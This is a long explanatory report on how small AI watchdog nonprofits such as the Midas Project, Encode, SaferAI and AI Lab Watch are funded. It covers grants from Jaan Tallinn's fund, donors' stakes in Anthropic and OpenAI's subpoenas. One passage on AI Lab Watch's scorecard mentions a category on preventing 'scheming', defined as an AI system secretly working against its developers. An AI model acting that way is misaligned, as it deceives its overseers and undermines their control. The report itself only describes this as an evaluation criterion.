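# Funding Dependence and Legal Pressure on AI Watchdog Nonprofits

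## The small organizations that watch AI developers

AI watchdogs are outside groups that track artificial intelligence companies and publish where their actions differ from their promises. They watch the companies that build the most capable AI models, which people in the field call developers or labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The watchdogs are much smaller, with a handful of staff each, and depend on donations. Most of the record concerns four of them: the Midas Project and Encode in the United States, SaferAI in France, and AI Lab Watch, a website that one researcher ran alone.

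Small AI watchdog groups face financial and legal pressure. Some of their donors hold stakes in the developers they watch. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents) on several of its critics, including the Midas Project and Encode. How much either pressure matters depends on what the groups do and how limited their resources are.

### Why outsiders do the checking

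Many safety promises are voluntary. In May 2024, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, they pledged to attack their own models to find flaws, to secure the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. No regulator enforced the deadline, so a company that missed it risked its reputation only if someone noticed and told people.

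Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project, and its 2024 launch post describes AI risk as partly a market failure, because competition pushes even cautious companies to cut corners and consumers who want slower progress have no obvious way to show that through what they buy. Johnston thought regulation was the most promising remedy but expected it to come too slowly, and proposed public pressure in the meantime. The model came from animal welfare. Groups such as The Humane League had threatened to expose food companies that used eggs from caged hens, and nearly all the US companies promised to stop. Johnston concedes in a footnote that nobody yet knows how far they will keep that promise. Campaigners who win pledges from AI companies also have to check whether the companies keep them.

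One reader of the post doubted the analogy. The reader argued that AI companies probably worry less about their public image than about losing employees to rivals or attracting regulation, so a campaign should aim at staff and policymakers. Johnston agreed with much of this, and The Midas Project now lists regulators, investors and the wider public on its website as the audience for its scorecards.

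AI developers still need to be checked. In July 2026 a third-party review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### Three groups that monitor and score

The Midas Project began in early 2024. Its first target was Cognition, a startup whose coding agent, Devin, writes and runs software on its own. Cognition had published no safety policy, and Johnston told a commenter that the company was too small to ignore a campaign. Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which fell well short of the risk evaluations the campaign wanted. In late 2024, in The Midas Project's funding request on the grants website Manifund, Johnston admitted that the group had no strong record of changing what companies do.

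The group's better-known work is documentation. Its Seoul Tracker, which went online after the February 2025 deadline passed, grades the sixteen signatories on five components of their pledge. The press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy ran as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, also credits OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with having written policies that address the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The ITU report discusses the tracker, which is notable for such a small organization.

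In June 2025 the Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, published the OpenAI Files. The OpenAI Files compiles documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture from hundreds of sources. It criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), which the two groups said would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations. More than 10,000 people also signed a joint open letter asking OpenAI seven questions about the plan. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

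In late 2024 the US tax authority approved the Midas Project as a 501(c)(3), the standard American charity status. Donors can deduct gifts to such a group from their taxable income, and Johnston noted that most mainstream foundations will not give without it. In return, most charities must file a Form 990 every year, a public return that shows income and spending but usually omits donors' names. When the project launched, a commenter on the launch post complained that nobody could tell who was behind it and that it might be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston replied that the law would make details of its funding public in annual filings. Those filings would show total funding but mostly not the donors' identities, which the commenter had asked about.

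In late 2024 the Midas Project had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. Johnston, its only full-time employee, estimated that it could operate for about a year on the money it held. Its largest institutional grant had been $31,000, and another $30,000 would have paid for a second full-time employee.

AI Lab Watch was smaller still. Zach Stein-Perlman announced it on April 30, 2024, in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describing it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person. A project with no legal entity has no country of registration, files no Form 990 and cannot easily take a foundation's money. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and holds grants for the project, but Stein-Perlman launched without one. The Safe AI Forum started under the sponsorship of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and became independent in 2025, according to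 *Fynn Heide*, FAR.AI's profile of the forum's director.

The site was a scorecard on which Stein-Perlman listed actions that developers ought to take and scored each company on them from public information. In the final version, Stein-Perlman marked seven companies harshly. One criterion was preparation to protect model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking institutions by the time AI massively speeds up research. No company scored above 5% on it, and five scored zero.

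In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced a rebuilt version of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Updates ended in September 2025. A notice on the site leaves open the possibility that Stein-Perlman will return or hand the project over, but Stein-Perlman's forum profile now lists AI Lab Watch as past work and "researching donation opportunities" as the current occupation.

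SaferAI, a French nonprofit that Siméon Campos founded in 2023, looks much more like an institution. By around early 2025 it had separate heads of research, policy, standards and product, according to Manifund's page for a grant to the group. Several had come from long careers in other fields, such as aviation standards and corporate risk management. Much of the rest of the team was junior, and Campos was living on other grants instead of a salary.

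SaferAI's most relevant work here is its ratings of how developers manage risk. Chow (2024) reported on the first round for TIME in October 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI scored worst. By July 2025, according to Semafor, SaferAI was rating companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the matter and 100% if it has implemented the measures in an exemplary way. The criteria include whether outside parties test the models and whether the company discloses how often it evaluates them.

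SaferAI also works with the kind of company it rates. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) told an audience that SaferAI advises governments and companies, and that it had co-written the risk management framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Helping to write the type of document it grades may well make SaferAI's grading better informed, but it is a tie to industry that neither Johnston nor Stein-Perlman described having.

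The Manifund grant is an example of how money reaches groups like these. Part of it was general support, which funds the organization as a whole rather than a named project. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, takes its primary corporate funding only as general support so that funders cannot steer its agenda, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. This protection is partial, because a funder who attaches no conditions can still decline to renew.

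The SaferAI grant was also a case of regranting, in which a donor gives an individual a budget and lets that person choose the recipients. The regrantor, Adam Gleave, declared no significant relationship with SaferAI's staff. The grant used most of the roughly $125,000 he had left and around a quarter of his whole Manifund budget. SaferAI's leaders had said they could use another $300,000 immediately and more than €2 million in all. Those figures also date from around early 2025 and describe what the group hoped to raise.

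The three groups measure different things. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker holds a company to a pledge it signed. Stein-Perlman held companies to a personal list of what they should do, and SaferAI holds them to its view of good risk management. A developer could keep every promise it made and still score badly with Stein-Perlman or SaferAI. The Midas Project is the clearest example of a watchdog in the strict sense of someone who catches broken promises.

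### Encode and the laws it worked for

Encode fits the word "watchdog" least well. Sneha Revanur started it in July 2020, aged 15, and it grew as a network of student volunteers before turning to coalitions and legislation. On its website, Encode calls itself a small advocacy team. It had three full-time employees in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*), and by August 2026 its website named ten staff, most of them in Washington.

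Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying records, lists Encode AI Corporation as a 501(c)(4), the American status for "social welfare" groups. This status suits Encode's work because it lets a group make lobbying its main business, while a 501(c)(3) may do only a limited amount. Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts, as ProPublica notes in its entry for *American Encore Inc*, an unrelated group of the same type. In a report that the U.S. Senate (2025) posted on July 21, 2025, Encode declared $50,000 in lobbying expenses for one reporting period, which gives little indication of the size of its whole budget.

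Encode formally sponsored SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, and helped pass New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act. Seve Christian, the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, now directs California policy at Encode, according to its staff page. Encode has also done some watchdog work. It co-led a coalition that fought over the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, and it filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) supporting some of Musk's arguments against the company. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode even though the organization mainly works on legislation and publishes no regular scores of the developers.

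SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and issue a transparency report when they deploy or substantially modify a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and share their assessments of catastrophic risk with it. The law protects whistleblowers and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, but in 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 tougher.

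New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires developers to report critical incidents sooner, within 72 hours. California's limit is 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Even Encode's founder, Revanur, does not claim a large immediate effect. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Revanur said that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and that the real gain was building up states' capacity to regulate.

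The two laws make some of the developers' promises legally binding, but the developers still write the promises, and neither law requires an independent auditor to check a company's conduct against its framework. Illinois's SB 315, which Encode also helped to pass, does require outside audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), says the first are due in 2028. Until then, the checking is left to state officials and anyone else willing to read the documents.

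In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore violated SB 53, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." Only the attorney general could act on the allegation. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines and that the case might become the law's first test.

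## Financial independence and funders with stakes in AI developers

A watchdog is financially independent of a donor if it could keep operating after that donor left. Very few small charities are independent of all their donors, so a more useful question is how dependent a group is, and on whom.

Editorial independence means that a group decides for itself what to publish. Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, promises that donors do not influence its news judgments. A newsroom can keep that promise even when one donor pays most of its bills. The appearance of independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would suspect after learning who funds the group. A watchdog that took money from an Anthropic investor and then criticized Anthropic all year would have good evidence of its editorial independence, but people at OpenAI could still suspect it of working for a rival. Determining whether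 such money changes what watchdogs publish is harder than finding out where it comes from.

### Measuring dependence

The standard theory of the subject is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that people who control the resources an organization needs have power over that organization. How much power they have depends on how badly the organization needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it or dictate its use, and whether the organization could get it elsewhere. By this reasoning, a foundation has a lot of power over a small AI watchdog, because the grant pays salaries, the foundation has no duty to renew it, and few other foundations fund this work.

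The simplest measure of dependence is the largest funder's share of income, which is that funder's gifts divided by the group's total income. Suppose two groups each raise and spend $500,000 a year and hold $150,000 in reserve. Group A gets $300,000 from one foundation and the rest from small donors, so its largest funder's share is 60%. Group B gets $50,000 from each of ten donors, so its share is 10%. If the foundation leaves, Group A loses $25,000 a month and its reserve covers the gap for six months. If one of Group B's donors leaves, its reserve covers the gap for three years.

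This measure can mislead when donors have something in common. If six of Group B's donors work for the same developer, a fall in that company's share price could make all six stop giving at once. Those six supply 60% of the group's income, the same share that Group A gets from its foundation. It makes sense to calculate the share twice, once for the largest donor and once for the largest set of donors who might stop giving at the same time.

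Outsiders can rarely calculate how much a small AI nonprofit depends on one donor. They can estimate it for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, because *Funders* on its website lists everyone who has given $70,000 or more. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50.1 million listed between June 2022 and October 2026. The total leaves out small donations, a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size, and income from paid work. Even so, Epoch AI could hardly continue at its present size if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

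### Jaan Tallinn's grants to the four watchdogs

The four watchdogs are much poorer than Epoch AI. Their clearest shared donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits outside evaluators to recommend grants. The fund's lists of recommendations are the best public record of money going to these groups. The table combines the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

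| Group | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | not on the list | $371,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| SaferAI | $95,000 | $311,000 |
| The Midas Project | $31,000 | not on the list |

These are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants. Each list also covers most but not all of the round's recommendations, so the Midas Project's absence in 2025 does not prove that it got nothing.

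The sums are small for Tallinn but large for the recipients. The three recommendations in 2025 total about $1.2 million, or 3.5% of a $34.33 million round. Encode, which had three full-time employees that October, was recommended for $516,000. SaferAI's $311,000 was close to the extra $300,000 that its leaders had said they could use immediately. Tallinn could drop all three groups without much changing his giving, but they would find it harder to do without his money. None of them publishes enough about its income to calculate the exact share that comes from him.

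The Midas Project had a broader funding base but very little money. Johnston told Manifund in late 2024 that most of its funding so far had come from individuals. The group had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for about $150,000 and received about $31,000, with no explanation. If the roughly $50,000 the group then had or expected included that whole grant, Tallinn supplied about 60% of that total.

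Johnston also reported hearing that some institutions found the group hard to support because its adversarial work exposed them to legal and reputational risk. A group that most foundations avoid depends more on its existing donors because it has fewer ways to replace one that leaves.

AI Lab Watch's money was to go through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports individual researchers only if they have a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone was itself listed to receive $1.3 million of Tallinn's money in the same round. Stein-Perlman had launched AI Lab Watch without funding, so Tallinn may well have been its only large donor. Updates to the site stopped in the same year the grant was recommended.

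People selected by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers can approve "speculation grants" before a round ends, and most recipients have the money within a month. The fund later subtracts these grants from the final award. AI Lab Watch received a speculation grant of $170,000, Encode one of $234,000, SaferAI one of $90,000 and The Midas Project one of $10,000. Because a full round takes six to eight months, the early payment may matter more than the final total to a group with only a few months' money left.

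### How the fund chooses

Twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, took part in 2025. Six sat on a Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three on a Freedom Track, and any of them could support any eligible applicant. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant grows. Tallinn draws similar curves for the money he entrusts to each recommender, and software calculates grant amounts from all the curves.

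Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a watchdog at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. After x dollars, the next dollar is worth 10 × (1 − x/200,000). If the recommender's best alternative is worth 4 per dollar, the watchdog gets $120,000, the point at which its next dollar is also worth 4.

An applicant's total is the sum of the three tracks' recommendations and that of a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore do more for a group than several lukewarm ones. The fund intended this, and it probably helps watchdogs, which tend to divide opinion. Recommenders may publicly disown a recommendation they dislike, but none did so for any of the four groups in either year.

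A group's income can also depend on very few people. The Freedom Track, whose recommenders were Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one person who chose to stay anonymous, supplied $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 and $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000. The six people on the Main Track recommended $12,000 for Encode and nothing for SaferAI. A year earlier, when Watson and Mowshowitz were also on the Freedom Track, it recommended $21,000 for Encode and nothing for SaferAI. Groups must reapply each round, and the fund warns them that different people may judge them differently.

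The fund has tried to make its grantees less dependent on it. Applicants can take part of their award as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too, and the fund raises the evaluations of those who agree. SaferAI took $111,000 of its award this way, with Tallinn matching outside donations dollar for dollar through the end of 2025. If SaferAI raised the full $111,000, its award and those donations would total $422,000, with 74% coming from Tallinn. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a larger research group, chose a rate that requires four outside dollars for each one from Tallinn, which does more to diversify its income.

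The fund also advertises its applicants to other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates what the recommenders would have done with a bigger budget. They would have given Encode $50,000 more and SaferAI $70,000 more if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $170,000 and $240,000 more if it had been $15 million larger.

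Tallinn makes the final decisions and can adjust the amounts or fund groups that the process did not endorse. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which handles the grants, can also refuse to facilitate one if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it began asking other organizations for advice on contested cases, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Nine organizations, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, agreed to take part, and five have kept their names private. The nine gave opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

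The panel has no formal power. The company first told evaluators that the panel could veto grants, but later called this a miscommunication. The arrangement still seems awkward because the company invited organizations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and they comment in confidence on others in their field. A watchdog that lost a grant after a bad review would not learn who wrote the review.

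The fund has used a conventional rule for recommenders' own conflicts of interest. In a 2021 round, recommenders declared their ties to applicants and voted on which ones counted as conflicts. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or direct money to it. Other recommenders could still do both. The 2025 results fit that pattern. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both sat on the Main Track, while nearly all of the $1.6 million recommended for their institute came from the Freedom Track.

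This rule covers evaluators with ties to applicants, but not a funder with ties to the companies that applicants monitor. The 2025 announcement does not mention Tallinn's investment in Anthropic.

For 2026, the fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, with results for the main round due in September. Epoch AI lists $451,000 from the fund in October 2026, so some of that money has probably been distributed. It is unclear whether any of the four watchdogs received a share.

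### Donors with ties to developers

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million round that the company announced in May 2021. He had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. His investment in Anthropic makes him a lab-linked funder of all four watchdogs. The fund recommended grants of his money to the Midas Project in 2024, AI Lab Watch in 2025, and Encode and SaferAI in both years.

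The stake gives Tallinn a reason to want watchdogs to go easy on Anthropic, and perhaps to be hard on its competitors. But his public positions do not look like those of someone protecting an investment. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would have held back Anthropic too.

Coefficient Giving has closer ties to Anthropic, through several people. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 round as Tallinn. In 2025 he reportedly moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which means he can't profit from it personally, but the nonprofit's wealth depends on Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in early 2025.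 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran much of the foundation's AI policy grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

The foundation committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from then until 2021.

Coefficient Giving matters here because of its size. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that its largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a research organization called Resolution. That is more than a hundred times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the four watchdogs over two years. A new group that wants to grow will eventually consider applying to Coefficient Giving. It is unclear whether any of its money has reached the Midas Project, Encode, SaferAI or AI Lab Watch, so its ties to Anthropic are mainly a concern for Epoch AI.

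Developers also give money directly. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, with several philanthropists, including Tallinn. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The developers' own industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

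None of the four watchdogs is among the 11 recipients in that announcement, who shared more than $5 million. The grants pay for technical projects, such as tests of whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The remaining money is also for narrow research projects, so a group that grades companies on their promises is unlikely to receive any of it.

One of the 11 is FAR.AI. Adam Gleave, who runs it, made the Manifund grant to SaferAI. The developers' money paid for FAR.AI's research, and Gleave was distributing a separate budget at Manifund, so no developer paid SaferAI through this route. But the connection shows how few people make the decisions in this field, and that the person choosing a watchdog's grant may lead an organization that developers support.

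Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI, is another donor with a stake in an AI developer. His past gifts to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn co-founded, became an issue in OpenAI's subpoenas.

### What the Midas Project's gift rule allows

Of the four, only The Midas Project has a clear published rule on such money. According to its page on the donation site Every.org, the group takes no "direct corporate contributions" from companies in the industries it monitors and no money from those companies' leadership. It may also refuse any gift that could reasonably compromise its independence or the appearance of it.

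The ban is easy to apply to a check from OpenAI or its chief executive, but most of the money described above comes from people the ban does not mention.

The ban covers only monitored companies and their leaders, so it allows the gift from an outside investor like Tallinn. This is defensible because shareholders do not write a company's safety policy, and some may want an outsider to check on management. But the lead investor in an early round can have more to gain from the company's success than many of its executives do, so leadership is the wrong test if the aim is to keep out people who profit when a developer looks good. The group could use its discretion to refuse investors, but it had already taken $31,000 of Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

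Ordinary employees can also give. An engineer has little say over company policy, and many engineers would like more outside scrutiny. But it is unclear under the rule whether a team leader counts as leadership. Jan Leike, for example, leads a research team at Anthropic and could afford to give $400,000 to a political group in 2026.

A former employee with shares is even further from leadership but may have just as large a financial interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked at OpenAI and now runs an investment fund that bets on AI, gave Epoch AI $200,000 through Manifund for a new test of AI systems. The Midas Project could accept a similar gift without breaking its ban, even if the donor still held shares.

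Regrantors are the hardest case because they choose who receives someone else's money. Manifund gives each regrantor a budget of $100,000 or more and calls choosing regrantors its most important decision. In August 2023, four regrantors, including Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, together gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group. The money was not Hubinger's, so a rule about donors would not have covered Hubinger's part in the decision. Such a rule would also be hard to apply if an executive at a developer funded an independent regrantor's budget, because the watchdog might not know whose money it was receiving.

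The Midas Project could close these gaps with a stricter rule, under which it would refuse money from anyone who holds shares in a developer or works for one, and would ask regrantors where their money comes from. This would be expensive, because the group would lose Tallinn's funding and could not easily replace it with small donations. A supporter's fundraiser on the Every.org page that the group shares with another charity had raised $490 from five people.

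It is unclear whether SaferAI or Encode has adopted a comparable written rule. Both could keep Tallinn's money under the Midas Project's wording. SaferAI would need a further rule for its work with companies such as G42, because a ban on gifts does not cover that work, even if the company pays for it.

Epoch AI relies on disclosure instead. It accepts work from developers, and its page lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Before agreeing to a project, its staff ask whether they will have full editorial independence over anything they publish. Epoch AI also says it invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it gains directly when the industry does well. It defends this by arguing that the gains would give it more money in a future where its work matters most.

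Disclosure has an advantage over a ban because readers can judge each financial tie for themselves, provided they learn of it in time. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and the public learned of this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model's results on it. Epoch AI admitted the next month that it should have been more open.

How much a nonprofit discloses also depends on its threshold for naming donors. Epoch AI names donors who give at least $70,000, and Proof News names those who give at least $5,000 a year. A $70,000 threshold would have hidden all of the Midas Project's 2024 donors, including Tallinn.

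Neither approach does much to limit how much of a group's funding comes from one donor. Epoch AI's list is a model of openness, and it shows that the organization depends almost completely on one foundation. The Midas Project could follow its own rule and still get most of its income from one Anthropic investor. A cap on each donor's share of the budget would address dependence directly, but a group with few donors would struggle to meet it.

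### The money expected from share sales

Most employees of AI developers hold part of their wealth in company shares that they cannot easily sell until the company lists on the stock market. They can then sell shares and give away some of the money. Transformer's July 2026 newsletter *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who expected newly rich employees to start looking for ways to influence AI policy within a year and to find too few kinds of organization to fund. He wanted AI safety donors to back a wider range of people and "uncorrelated bets" before the money arrived.

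This is a plausible forecast. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had already listed its shares by then, and Anthropic was preparing to. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Other staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had promised to match.

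Some employees are already giving much more than the watchdogs' budgets. Transformer reported that Amodei and four colleagues had given over $3.1 million to Public First, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that favors AI safety. That is more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all four watchdogs in 2024 and 2025 combined. These political donations do not show that the same people would pay for someone to grade their employer.

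Employees appear willing to fund causes their bosses dislike. OpenAI staff gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that openly opposes Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs. So it would be wrong to treat every gift from a developer's employee as the company's money.

The new donors could reduce a watchdog's dependence on Tallinn. Relying on staff from several rival companies would be healthier than relying on one investor. But if most of the donors came from Anthropic, the group would be replacing one Anthropic shareholder with many. Even if each supplied only 1% of the budget, a fall in Anthropic's share price would affect them all at once. SpaceX's shares, for example, were already trading below their $135 offer price by July 2026.

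The Midas Project's rule would produce some odd results. The group could accept $10,000 from an Anthropic engineer but not from Amodei. If Anthropic matched the engineer's gift, the group would have to return the company's half.

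## Whether lab-linked money changes what watchdogs publish

The case that Tallinn's money biases the watchdogs rests on four claims: he gains when Anthropic looks good or a rival looks bad, the watchdogs need him, they know about his stake, and they adjust what they publish because of it. The first three only establish a motive, so the case fails unless the fourth is also true.

Tallinn does have something to gain from a good rating for Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), SaferAI's own study of twelve companies, cites research suggesting that developers respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so a bad rating could hurt it more than most developers. Still, a few points on a small nonprofit's scorecard would hardly change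 the value of Tallinn's shares.

Some watchdogs need him more than others. SaferAI and Encode would struggle to replace his money. AI Lab Watch started with no funding and no affiliations, so Stein-Perlman could evidently publish without him, at least for a while.

Tallinn's grantees almost certainly know about his stake in Anthropic, because the company's 2021 funding round was public and following AI companies is their job. But that doesn't mean they know what he wants. A grantee who guessed from his public statements would probably conclude that he wants every AI developer, including Anthropic, to slow down.

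### Pressure, self-censorship and selection

Money could change what watchdogs publish in three ways. The least subtle is direct pressure, where a funder asks for a change or threatens to stop paying. This tends to leave evidence, such as an email or an angry former employee's account. No such evidence appears to have surfaced about Tallinn and the four watchdogs.

Watchdog writers can censor themselves without a funder asking them to. They might drop a paragraph, hold a finding until after a grant decision, or pick an easier target. Outsiders rarely see this happen, and the writers may not notice it either. Over time, though, it should show up as milder criticism of a company after one of its investors starts funding the watchdog.

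Selection works differently because funders back people who already agree with them, so nobody has to change their mind. Suppose twenty researchers want to start watchdogs. Ten think Anthropic is the most careful developer, and ten think it is as reckless as the rest. A funder who shares the favorable view backs eight from the first group and two from the second, and the other ten researchers find other jobs. Now 80% of working watchdogs favor Anthropic, although the original twenty were evenly split. Each of them is sincere, and an investigator who asked them about pressure from the funder would find no evidence of it.

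In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner built a formal model of how company funding can bias a field without corrupting any scientist. Their simulated scientists use different methods, some of which happen to favor a company's product. The company funds the scientists who use those methods, those scientists produce more, and newcomers copy the productive ones, so the field drifts toward the company's preferred answer. Their historical example is a class of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Many researchers took this as a sign of benefit until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

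Tallinn could also select like-minded grantees without considering his Anthropic shares. If he believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that a careful developer is better than a careless one, that would explain both his investment and his grants to people with the same worries. Selling the shares would remove the conflict of interest but not the selection. A promise of editorial independence wouldn't remove it either, because this kind of selection doesn't require anyone to interfere with the editing.

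The field is small enough for this to be a real concern. Zvi Mowshowitz sat on the Survival and Flourishing Fund track that supplied nearly all of the money recommended for Encode and SaferAI in 2025. Gallagher's 2026 article for the Midas Project's newsletter, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's safety policy to support the group's own reading. The citation is fair, but people who share an outlook can easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

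### How the watchdogs score the developers

All three watchdogs that grade developers have ranked Anthropic first. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker gave it a B- in February 2025, the highest grade awarded, and gave an F to six of the pledge's sixteen signatories, according to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Meta and xAI were among the ten that had not publicly fulfilled every part of it.

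SaferAI first rated six companies in October 2024. TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that Anthropic led, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak," and Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak." Anthropic led again in SaferAI's second round, which TIME covered in July 2025, and in the study by Stelling and colleagues. It also came first on the final scorecard from AI Lab Watch (2025), current as of July 13 that year.

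Two other scorecards offer a comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their promises to the US government, using documents published by the end of 2024. Its four authors were at Brown, Harvard and Stanford.

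| Scorer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| SaferAI, July 2025, in TIME | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| SaferAI, December 2025, by Stelling and colleagues | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 66.7% | not scored |

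AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic the clearest lead. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls," but the weights don't seem to have mattered much. If all seven categories counted equally, the order would be the same, with Anthropic at about 26%, DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%. DeepMind beat Anthropic on preventing scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers), on security and on planning. Anthropic was strong on risk assessment, but it would still have come first by about one point if that category's entire 27% weight had gone to scheming instead.

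Any bias must therefore be in the individual scores or the choice of categories. All seven categories concern extreme risks or research on them. A watchdog that cared mainly about copyright, children's safety or jobs would have chosen different categories, and Anthropic might not have ranked first.

SaferAI's ranking is much more fragile. Its study gives equal weight to four parts of risk management. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analyzing them (28% to 21%). Anthropic scored slightly higher on treating them (41% to 38%) and much higher on governance (49% to 35%). Without governance, OpenAI would have led by about three points.

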